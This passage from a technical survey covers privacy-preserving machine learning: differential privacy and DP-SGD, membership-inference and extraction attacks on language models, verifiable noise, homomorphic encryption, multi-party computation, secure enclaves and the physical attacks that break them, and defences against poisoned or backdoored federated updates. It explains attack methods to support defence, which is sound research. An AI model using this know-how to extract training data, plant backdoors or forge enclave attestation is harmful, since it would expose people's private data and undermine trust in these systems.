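Under differential privacy, including a record can multiply the chance of any result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ for failures. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna's record was used to train a cancer model. If δ is negligible, studying a model with an epsilon of 1 can raise that figure to at most 2.7%. With an epsilon of 10, the limit is 99.6%, which is close to certainty. Real attacks usually fall far short of that limit, but the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that reaches it.

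Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from drawing general conclusions. If the model predicts more cancer among smokers, an insurer can use that against Anna, a smoker, whether or not her record was in the training data.

Two epsilons are not always comparable, because researchers define a small change to the data differently. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as replacing one record with another, instead of adding or removing one. The same training run can have a different epsilon under each definition.

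### Private gradient descent

The usual way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a variant of gradient descent that Martin Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. At each step the trainer picks a random batch of *B* examples and computes a separate gradient g<sub>i</sub> for each one. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length *C*, adds the gradients up, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by *B*:

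$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

Let *C* be 1 and suppose a batch has the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), with lengths 5 and 0.5. Clipping shortens the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second alone, so the sum is (0.9, 1.2). Without the first example it would have been (0.3, 0.4), a shift of exactly 1. No example can shift the sum further than that, however unusual it is, so the trainer knows how much noise it needs. (The same cap limits how far one malicious participant can push the model.)

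Every step leaks a little, so the trainer has to add up the leakage over the run. If each of *T* steps uses the whole dataset, a standard accounting method gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, one step has an epsilon of 5.3 and a hundred steps have an epsilon of 98. Raising σ to 10 lowers the epsilon for a hundred steps to 5.3.

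Choosing batches at random limits how much epsilon grows over a long run. A record that isn't in a batch cannot leak from that step, and an observer doesn't know which batches contained it. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way from scratch. The run took 100,000 steps with a σ of only 0.61, yet its epsilon is 2. Each piece of text had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch.

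### Protecting a record or a person

VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate record. For seven copies, the general rule for groups of records gives an epsilon of 14, which allows the probability of a given training result to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. Someone whose writing appears on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful guarantee for all of it together.

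A federated project on phones can do better by clipping each client's whole update and adding noise to it, which protects everything on the phone at once. This is the wrong unit of protection for hospitals, because it would hide whether a given hospital took part, which is usually public, and would need far too much noise when there are few hospitals. Each hospital can instead run DP-SGD on its own records. If a patient has one record at each of two hospitals, and both promise an epsilon of 2, the patient's combined epsilon is up to 4.

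Anyone assessing a differential privacy claim therefore has to ask what the epsilon applies to. The US standards agency NIST has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which covers common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, clients send clipped updates to a server that adds the noise, so they have to trust the server. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it, so it doesn't have to trust anyone. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

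The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each entry, for 10,000 clients, a clipping length of 1 and σ = 1.

| Arrangement | Each client adds | Noise in the sum | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Local | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Distributed | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Independent noise partly cancels, so 10,000 draws add up to only 100 times one draw. Local noise still leaves the average 100 times noisier than central noise does, and a project using it would need 100 million clients to match the accuracy of central noise with 10,000. Distributed noise matches that accuracy with the original 10,000 clients, which is why Google combined it with secure aggregation for Smart Text Selection.

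A share of 0.01 gives almost no protection by itself, so the guarantee depends on the other clients. If a fifth of them drop out, the noise in the sum falls to 0.89. If half of them secretly help the server, they can subtract their own shares, leaving 0.71. Clients therefore add somewhat more than an equal share. The noise does protect against a server that sends rigged models to everyone except its victim, because the other clients still add their shares.

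### Noise in peer-to-peer training

Peer-to-peer training has no central server to add noise, but it may not need full local noise, because a participant who sees only part of the traffic learns less than a server would. Suppose a model travels from one participant to the next, and each adds an update and some noise. Whoever receives it right after Anna sees her update masked only by her own noise. Someone a hundred places after Anna sees it masked by the noise of a hundred participants, which is ten times as large in total, so for a single pass the epsilon is roughly ten times smaller. Researchers call this kind of guarantee network differential privacy.

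The benefit depends on who Anna's neighbours are. If the participants on either side of her collude, they can compare the model before and after her turn, and then only her own noise protects her. Sybil identities make this easier. Choosing the route at random helps because the same participants are then seldom next to each other. In a run like Covenant-72B, everyone can download every update, so the benefit disappears.

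### Attacks on the finished model

The two main attacks on a finished model are membership inference and extraction (getting the model to reproduce training text).

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest known membership attacks on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The attacker trains 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so each passage is in the training data of about half the models. To test a passage, the attacker compares its loss under models that trained on it with its loss under models that didn't, and checks which group the target model resembles. The study required training more than 4,000 models.

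The attack's AUC is the chance that it scores a random training passage above a random outside one, so guessing gives 0.5. For models that saw each passage once, with the usual ratio of data to parameters, AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 and did not rise steadily with model size. Repetition made the attack stronger. Against a 44-million-parameter model, its AUC was 0.62 after one pass over the training data, but 0.74 after two passes over half as much data. This suggests a higher risk for federated projects with small datasets, which clients usually go through many times.

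Any model with an epsilon of 1 and a negligible δ has an AUC of at most e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The unprotected models trained in a single pass were already below that, so a modest AUC does not show that a model is private. The AUC is an average over ordinary web text and can be modest even when a few records are badly exposed, whereas differential privacy covers every record and every possible attack.

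Participants in federated learning can also attack during training. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that the likely attackers are insiders, who see updates and many successive versions of the model and may be able to tamper with it. Results from attacks on a single finished model therefore understate what these insiders can do.

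To test for extraction, Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma produced no exact or near matches, while every ordinary Gemma model tested produced some. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker can extract a passage and how easily a membership attack detects it, so passing one test is little evidence of passing the other. Differential privacy limits both kinds of attack. If an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of getting Anna's phone number from a model trained without her record, including her record at an epsilon of 2 would raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million.

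### What privacy costs in quality

VaultGemma is much weaker than a current model of its size. The table gives percentage scores on tests of school science (ARC-E), sentence completion (HellaSwag), social reasoning (SIQA) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | SIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
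| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | – | 6.0 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of it comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2's data and design rather than from privacy. The biggest loss is on TriviaQA, which makes sense because a rare fact may appear in only a few training sequences, and the noise is meant to hide the effect of any single sequence.

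The scores also don't reflect how much computation training took. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over its data. By the usual rule of thumb, that is 3 × 10²³ operations, almost two thirds of what Covenant-72B used for a model 72 times larger.

Most of that computing went into batches of about 518,000 sequences. Training adds noise to each of the gradient's billion entries, so the total length of the noise is about σ*C* times the square root of a billion, divided by the batch size. For VaultGemma this is 4% of the clipping length *C*, which is the longest the average gradient can be. With a batch of 1,000 and the same σ, the noise would be 19 times as long as *C*.

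*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to allocate a computing budget when training with differential privacy. The team trained models of up to 778 million parameters with 18 levels of noise, and fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps, and the ratio of noise to batch size. For a given budget, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one, because the computing saved is better used on larger batches. Well-chosen settings needed 5 to 100 times less computing than the baseline settings. But extra computing sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the trainer also had more data or accepted a larger epsilon. A hospital network with a fixed number of patients would then have to accept weaker privacy to improve its model much further.

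Differential privacy is more practical for small models with many users. Google uses it with federated learning to train the next-word models in its Gboard keyboard. These models have only a few million parameters, and thousands of phones can contribute to each training round.

Open runs are at the opposite extreme. If Covenant-72B had used noise with σ = 1 to protect each participant's whole update, the noise vector, covering 72 billion weights and averaged over 17 participants, would have been about 16,000 times longer than the longest possible average update. Protecting individual text sequences would be more realistic, because each participant processes many of them per round, but the run would still need far larger batches than an ordinary one.

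### Testing a claimed epsilon from outside

In *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (2022), Usynin, Ziller and colleagues wrote that verifying distributed training "comes in direct conflict" with privacy, since a checker might have to inspect sensitive data. The noise added for differential privacy is especially hard to verify, because anyone can subtract it once it is published, while a trainer who keeps it secret can leave it out or rerun the training until the random draws give a more accurate model. The result alone doesn't show whether the trainer cheated, because a very small draw is unlikely but legitimate.

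Trainers have a motive to add less noise than they claim, since less noise means a better model. They can also make errors in clipping or sampling by accident, and these are hard to notice. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention that Apple was unclear about the exact epsilon of a system it had deployed.

An auditor can test a claim by attacking the model. If the attack correctly flags a share TPR of training records and wrongly flags a share FPR of others, then

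$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

An attack that finds 20% of the training records with 1% false alarms shows that epsilon is at least 3, which disproves a claim that it is 1. A failed attack doesn't confirm the claim, because a better attack may exist. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite a 2023 audit that measured an epsilon of 1.6 for a model whose proven upper limit was 8. Auditors can narrow such gaps if they see the intermediate updates, but the trainer wants to hide those. They may also have to train very many models.

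Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that testing from outside can never confirm any level of privacy. They describe a training service that behaves privately unless a request carries a valid digital signature, in which case it reveals the data. An auditor without the secret key cannot produce such a signature, and so could send requests for years and see nothing wrong. The proof needs only the standard assumption that secure digital signatures exist.

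### Proving that the noise is honest

An auditor who wants confirmation has to be involved in the training. In Confidential-DPproof, the trainer commits to its dataset and a random string *k* before the auditor sends a random string *r*. The trainer then combines the two strings bit by bit into a seed, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The trainer cannot control the seed because it fixed *k* before seeing *r*, and the auditor cannot work out the seed without knowing *k*.

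All later randomness comes from this seed. To make noise, the trainer expands it into pairs of random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$n = \sigma C\sqrt{-2\ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2)$$

which has exactly the required Gaussian distribution. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the trainer used this noise, clipped every gradient and ran the agreed number of steps, without revealing the data, the seed or the model. The auditor calculates epsilon from the public settings. One detail does not quite fit. The software shuffles the data and cuts it into batches, whereas the calculation assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that proper sampling would cost almost nothing extra.

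Bell and colleagues reduce the work by checking only the final solution, not the training steps. Their method applies to convex problems, in which every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. The trainer proves that the gradient at its solution is nearly zero, which means the solution is close to the best one, and then adds jointly generated noise. For a dataset of 60,000 records, the trainer repeats this about 16 times on smaller and smaller portions of the data, and needs to prove only one gradient per record in total.

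*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs to neural networks and federated clients. A client proves each step separately, then folds the proofs into one of about 4 KB, which the server checks before accepting the update.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | Simple classifier on ready-made image features, ε = 0.55 | About 100 hours for 225 steps | The auditor who took part |
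| Bell and colleagues | Simple classifier, zeros against other digits | About 3 hours | The auditor who took part, in the version they tested |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | Image network with 11 million parameters, ε = 2.92 | 86 minutes for 20 batches | Anyone, in about 5 milliseconds |

These times are not directly comparable because the tasks and machines differ. Bell and colleagues describe their check as less work than training. It computes fewer gradients but takes longer than the training, which took under 20 seconds. In the VeriDP test, proving took about 8 seconds per image, so one pass over the 50,000 training images would take one processor core nearly five days. At the same rate per parameter and example, proving VaultGemma's training would take that core more than a million years. Proofs of private training are practical today for small models, or for the last layer of a larger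 model whose other layers were trained on public data.

VeriDP needs no auditor during training, but it weakens the protection of the seed. In one version, the client computes the seed from its own secret string alone, so it can try many strings before committing to one. With 100,000 parameters, a million attempts would shrink the noise by only about 1%, though the client could look for noise that is small in one direction it cares about. The federated version has a more serious weakness. As Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe it, the seed is a hash of the training run's name, the round, the step and the client's dataset commitment. The server knows all four, so it can recompute the noise and subtract it unless the client also mixes in a secret.

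Even a sound proof covers only the training procedure. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a trainer who manipulates its data beforehand can obtain a valid certificate for a model that protects some people much less than the certificate implies.

When thousands of clients add noise, each would have to prove that it did so honestly. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) rejects Confidential-DPproof for this purpose because it sends too much data back and forth. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) offers a lighter method for simple statistics, in which the client commits to its value and the server then supplies part of the randomness. The server's part must reveal nothing about the final noise, or the server could remove some of it. A client can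 still avoid unfavourable noise by pretending to lose its connection, and if many do so, the remaining noise is biased.

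## Running a model on machines that cannot read it: encryption and secure hardware

Adding noise, which can hide one record among thousands, does not work for hiding a prompt from the machine that processes it, because the user wants an exact answer to that prompt. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation let machines compute on data they cannot read. A secure enclave does decrypt the data, but only inside a protected part of the processor. The first two methods are slow, but their security rests on mathematics. Enclaves run at almost full speed, but their security depends on hardware that its owner may be able to tamper with.

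### Computing on encrypted numbers

In homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts an input, a server computes on the encrypted version (the ciphertext), and only the user can decrypt the result. *FESC* (2026) puts the defining property in one line:

$$\mathsf{Dec}\big(\mathsf{Eval}(f, \mathsf{Enc}(x))\big) \approx f(x)$$

A toy version shows how this is possible. Let the secret key be 123 and let all arithmetic be modulo 1,000. To encrypt a digit *m*, the user picks a random number *a* and a small random error *e*, and sends the pair (*a*, *b*), where

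$$b = 123a + 100m + e \pmod{1000}$$

With *a* = 7 and *e* = 2, the digit 3 becomes (7, 163). With *a* = 5 and *e* = −1, the digit 4 becomes (5, 14). The server adds the pairs to get (12, 177). The user computes 177 − 12 × 123 = 701 (modulo 1,000), rounds this to 700 and reads off 7. The server can also multiply an encrypted digit by a number it knows. Doubling (7, 163) gives (14, 326), which the user decrypts to 604 and rounds to 600, giving 6.

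Those two operations are enough for a linear layer, which only multiplies inputs by known weights and adds them up. But the error grew from 2 to 4 when the server doubled the ciphertext, and once it passes 50 the user rounds to the wrong digit. Real schemes use keys of a thousand or more numbers. The scheme behind most encrypted language models, CKKS, packs tens of thousands of values into one ciphertext and treats the remaining error as a loss of precision.

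Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder. The result no longer has the simple form above, and the server needs evaluation keys from the user to restore it. Each multiplication also reduces the number of further multiplications the ciphertext can support. When none are left, the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a step called bootstrapping. Attention layers need these multiplications because they multiply queries by attention keys, and both depend on the prompt.

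A bigger obstacle is that the server can only add and multiply. A transformer also uses exponentials, division and square roots, and the server has to replace each with a polynomial that is accurate over a chosen range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, give a bound on the degree *d* that is enough to keep the error below τ:

$$d \ge h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$$

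Here *h* is half the width of the range, and *C* and *s* depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, a range twice as wide needs a polynomial of twice the degree. This is a problem for language models, because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest and widen the range for all of them. Fan and colleagues reduce these extreme values by putting a fixed public prefix before the prompt and rotating the weights in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged. They set the ranges from ordinary text and add a safety margin, but acknowledge that an unusual prompt could still produce values outside them.

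In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) combine CKKS with a second scheme, TFHE, which handles one value at a time but can look up any function in an encrypted table. They tested the combination on softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. Softmax takes an exponential of every score but needs only one division, by the total. For 1,024 scores, it took 44 seconds with CKKS alone, 58 seconds with TFHE alone, and 22 seconds with CKKS for the exponentials and TFHE for the division.

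### How fast encrypted models run

Generating text is harder than reading a prompt because the model has to process each token it chooses before choosing the next. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports that earlier systems needed a round trip to the user for every token. Kanpak and Unat's system chooses the token under encryption and feeds it back into the model, so the user can go offline until the answer is ready. This is slow. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, took 544 seconds per token after an initial 77 minutes for the prompt. Yu and colleagues report 79 seconds per step for a model of that size on an older chip.

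*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduces computation by encrypting only the sensitive part of the input. Its system accepts 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128, which would suit a confidential question about a public document. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that automatically divides encrypted work among several chips. On one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, it processed a 128-token prompt in 94.5 seconds, compared with 366 seconds for Fan and colleagues' system two months earlier. Eight chips were only 3.7 times as fast as one, because many steps have to wait for others.

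The fastest result is Bel-0, an encrypted version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that the Belgian-American start-up Belfort released on 30 November 2026. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) gives its speed as two tokens per second, and Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the more exact figure of 1.7.

| System | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
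| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | Read a 128-token prompt | 25 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Generate one token | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | Generate one token, with 512 tokens of context | 311 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | Generate one token without the user's help | 544 s |
| Belfort | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 B200 | Generate one token | about 0.6 s |

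The academic figures for generating text are less reliable than they look. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 97 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on an A100. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt that system in their own software, it took 490 seconds on the same type of chip. Both teams timed the parts of the model separately and added up the times.

*Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a review that predates Bel-0's release, estimates that encrypted models run roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary ones. It concludes that the method now works for large models but remains impractical for many uses where someone is waiting for a response. Bel-0 weakens that conclusion for short tasks, but it handles at most 513 tokens, including a prompt of up to 128, and serves one user at a time. Belfort estimates that sharing chips among several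 users would yield 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $360 per million tokens.

Bel-0's public preview also doesn't yet provide the privacy Belfort advertises. All users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. Belfort discloses this and tells people to use only test data. Individual keys already work in its tests, but each user has to upload about 45 GB of evaluation keys once.

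### What encryption leaves exposed

All of this protects the prompt and the answer. Fan and colleagues state that their system does not protect the weights, which the server holds unencrypted. A company that serves its model on its own machines can accept that, but a company that rents strangers' machines would be giving its weights to the hosts.

The owner could encrypt the weights too. With the settings in *Cachemir*, a full-size ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and takes up about 29 MB, roughly 440 times the space those numbers need at 16 bits. Eight billion encrypted weights would fill about 7 TB. Every linear layer would also have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which takes more computation than multiplying them by unencrypted weights. If one key protected both the weights and the prompts, whoever held it could read both, so the owner and the user would have to share control of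 decryption.

Encryption also doesn't show that the server did the computation the user asked for. Belfort points out that a server could run a model that needs less compute and still return a valid ciphertext. To rule that out, the user would need a separate proof of the computation or a way to repeat it.

Federated learning is a much easier case because the server only has to add up the clients' updates. Clients can encrypt their updates and let the server sum the ciphertexts, which avoids most of the overhead described above. If every client holds the decryption key, one client who helps the server can expose everybody's updates, so a safer design splits the key among the clients.

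### Splitting each number among several machines

Multi-party computation hides both the input and the weights by splitting every number into random shares. In the version *SecureRouter* (2026) describes, the user holds one share and the model's provider holds the other.

This example again uses arithmetic modulo 100, with 7 and 5 as the private numbers. We split 7 into 62 and 45, and 5 into 91 and 14. The first machine holds 62 and 91, the second holds 45 and 14, and each pair looks random. To add the private numbers, each machine adds its own shares, which gives 53 and 59. These sum to 112, which is 12 modulo 100. The machines don't have to communicate until they reveal the answer.

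Multiplication is different. If *x* and *y* each consist of two shares, then

$$xy = (x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2) = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2$$

and neither machine can compute the two middle terms, because each combines one machine's share with the other's. The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*. The machines receive shares of all three in advance. They then reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which disclose nothing because *a* and *b* are random, and use

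$$xy = c + db + ea + de$$

For *x* = 7 and *y* = 5, let the triple be 4, 9 and 36. Then *d* = 3 and *e* = −4, and the formula gives 36 + 27 − 16 − 12 = 35. Each machine can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, since *d* and *e* are public. But the machines had to exchange messages, and they cannot reuse that triple, because reuse would reveal how the new numbers differ from the old ones.

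Machines can handle a whole matrix multiplication in one such exchange, so linear layers are tolerably fast. Non-linear functions need many exchanges. Even a ReLU does, because the sign of a number depends on both shares. Softmax and the normalisation steps in a transformer need comparisons, exponentials and divisions, and each step has to wait for the previous one. If a model has 32 layers, each layer needs 50 exchanges and each exchange takes 4 milliseconds, the machines would spend 6.4 seconds per token waiting for messages.

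*SharedRequest* (2026) lists several systems that replace these functions with approximations that are faster to compute, but concludes that the computing and communication required still limit practical use. On LLaMA-7B, multi-party computation took about 200 seconds to produce one token from an eight-token prompt, and the machines exchanged 1.8 GB. Smaller models that read text but don't generate it are faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports processing 128 tokens with BERT-large, a model of about 340 million parameters, on two servers with one graphics chip each. This took a quarter less time than the previous best system, or about three seconds if the published figure is in milliseconds. That time excludes preparing single-use keys before each query.

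The protection fails if the machines' operators pool their shares. Two hospitals or two large companies may have good reasons not to. Strangers on the internet offer much less assurance, because a Sybil attacker could own both machines. The user can avoid that risk by holding one share, but then the user's device has to help compute every layer and handle gigabytes of traffic.

Most of these protocols also assume that everyone follows the rules. If the second machine in the addition above reported 60 instead of 59, the answer would be 13 and nobody would notice. Stronger protocols attach a secret checksum to every share so that the other party can detect such changes, but this requires more computation and communication.

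### Secure enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a protected area in which the processor decrypts data that arrive encrypted. The processor encrypts the data again before sending them to the memory chips. The operating system, the cloud company's staff and other programs on the machine are supposed to have access only to ciphertext. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that run language models.

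Attestation gives users a reason to believe that they are dealing with a real enclave running the right program. Rizzini and colleagues set out the calculation as follows.

1. The hardware measures what it has loaded. It computes a short fingerprint *m* = H(code ‖ configuration ‖ initial state), where H is a hash function, so any change to the program changes *m*.
2. The user sends a nonce, a random number never used before.
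3. The processor signs *m*, the nonce and some optional data with a private key that is supposed never to leave the hardware. The result is called a quote.
4. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer vouches for. The fresh nonce shows that nobody is replaying an old quote.
5. The user compares *m* with the value expected for the approved program.

The optional data usually include a public key that the enclave has just created. If the checks pass, the user encrypts the prompt with that key, and only the program the user has just identified can read it. The quote therefore supports both privacy and verifiability, whereas homomorphic encryption hides the prompt without showing what the server did. An auditor could also use an enclave to test a model without seeing its weights.

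The quote shows only which code started running, so somebody still has to read that code and establish that it doesn't write prompts to a log. The expected value is useful only if independent people can build the program from its published source and get the same fingerprint. If the program loads the weights after the measurement, *m* doesn't identify the model that is running unless the program also hashes the weights and includes the result in the quote.

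Attestation also does not guarantee that the input is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report from a named website. Trusted hardware can show that the report came from that site, but not that the report is correct. It also cannot show that a federated client's training records are accurate.

The main attraction of enclaves is speed. Phala's *Confidential LLMs*, from a company that sells enclave hosting, reports that protected H100 and H200 chips run at 95% to 99% of normal speed, including for a 405-billion-parameter model on eight H200s. At 95%, a token that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take about 21. The figure deserves some caution because a seller published it and because the same page says the model needs 52 trillion operations per token, about 64 times the usual estimate of two per parameter.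 But even if the slowdown were several times larger than Phala says, enclaves would still be far faster than Bel-0 while running a model 50 times the size.

### Enclaves in use

The largest services of this kind belong to companies that run their own data centres. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. As Apple describes it, the phone encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in a public log. The servers delete the request after answering it, and outside researchers can inspect the software. Private Processing, which Meta described in 2025, uses enclaves for AI features in WhatsApp. It sends requests through an outside relay so that Meta doesn't learn which user made them.

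Google applies the idea to federated statistics from its Gboard keyboard. In the system it described in 2025, phones encrypt their data and specify which programs may process them. A key service, which itself runs in enclaves, releases the decryption key only to an attested program that the phone has approved, and that program publishes only totals with noise added. Individual data are readable inside the enclave. Google's one-message protocol of May 2026 avoids this weakness because its enclave only has to add the data, which it can do while they are encrypted. A language model in an enclave lacks this protection because it has to work on the decrypted prompt.

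### When the owner attacks the machine

Rizzini and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly weakened enclaves through flaws in processor design. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates. In the autumn of 2025, academic groups published three physical attacks that are harder to fix: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three interfere with the connection between a processor and its memory chips. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others. Together, the attacks affected enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. TEE.fail affected recent processors that use the current generation of memory.

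WireTap and TEE.fail were more damaging for verifiability, because they recovered keys that processors use to sign quotes. With such a key, an attacker can sign a quote for an enclave that doesn't exist. A user would complete all five steps, find nothing wrong, and send the prompt to an ordinary computer whose owner can read it. Privacy and verification both fail in this case, because both depend on the same key. TEE.fail also showed that this undermines Nvidia's protected graphics chips, since their security depends partly on the processor beside them.

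Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and they did not promise fixes. This position is reasonable for their main customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mostly fears hackers and dishonest administrators. The cloud company has a reputation to protect, and its data centres have guards and cameras, so it is hard for anyone to attach equipment to a server without being noticed.

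In decentralised serving, the attacker may be the machine's owner, who can open it and work on it privately for months. Stealing model weights that cost millions of dollars to train would justify spending $1,000 on equipment. One success is enough, because a single extracted key can support many false enclaves until the manufacturer revokes it. Physical attacks, which manufacturers exclude from their threat models, are therefore the ones that an organiser of strangers' machines should worry about most.

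An organiser can respond by accepting only enclaves in data centres it recognises. This restores much of the protection but excludes most volunteers and brings back the need to trust an operator. Splitting the model across enclaves would limit how much of the weights one compromised machine reveals, though its owner could still try to recover prompts from the activations passing through it.

### How firm the cryptography is

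Homomorphic encryption has no such physical weakness, but its guarantee holds only "assuming you haven't cracked the cryptography", as Kun (2026) writes about Google's software for encrypted programs in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*. That condition deserves more attention since July 2026, when Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the next day. It relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, which asks for the hidden transformation between two descriptions of the same regular grid of points. CKKS and TFHE rely on a different problem, learning with errors, where an attacker must find a secret from equations blurred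 by small errors, like the pairs in the toy example. CKKS uses a more structured variant called ring learning with errors. Breaking HAWK therefore does not break either of them, although both problems concern lattices and a general advance in lattice algorithms could affect both. The episode is still a reason to be less reassured when human experts have not found an attack. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to further cryptographic findings, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders cannot check how far those findings reach while the restriction lasts. Users of homomorphic encryption can choose larger keys as a precaution, which makes computation even slower, but this would not protect prompts they have already sent, because a host can store the ciphertexts and decrypt them if an attack is found later.

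## Detecting harmful updates when individual updates are hidden

Masks and encryption prevent a server from reading a client's update, and therefore from detecting that it is harmful. The usual defences against poisoned updates compare the updates with one another and discard outliers, but secure aggregation is designed to prevent anyone from seeing individual updates. An enclave could run the comparison privately, but this requires trusting the hardware.

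A server can eventually notice an attack that makes the whole model worse, because accuracy stops improving, but it may miss a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact.

### How one client can move an average

Suppose five clients each propose a change to the same weight. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The fifth can make the average −5 by sending −29, since (4 − 29)/5 = −5. It can produce any other average in the same way, because nothing limits what it sends. It doesn't need to know the other updates precisely. Late in training they are small, so it can come close by multiplying its desired change by the number of clients.

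The median of the five values is 1.0, however extreme the fifth one is. A size limit also works. If the server rejects any value whose size exceeds 1.5, the average of the rest is 1.0. If it shrinks −29 to −1.5 instead, the average is 0.5, which is wrong but not disastrous. For an update with many entries, "size" usually means its length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) or the size of its largest entry.

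*ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes several more elaborate rules. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging. Krum measures how far each update lies from its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total distance. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small trusted dataset and gives more influence to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own.

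Medians, trimmed means and Krum all compare updates, and comparisons are the slow part of computing on encrypted or split numbers. A size limit is much easier to combine with secure aggregation because it applies to each update separately. Each client can prove that its update is small enough without revealing it.

### Proving the size of a hidden update

In input validation, the client commits to its update, masks it, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within a set limit.

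Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use an old theorem for the proof, which says that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose the limit on length is 10 and the update is (3, 4, 5). Its squares add up to 50, which is 50 short of 10². The client finds four squares that fill the gap, such as 5² + 4² + 3² + 0², and proves that

$$3^2+4^2+5^2+5^2+4^2+3^2+0^2 = 10^2$$

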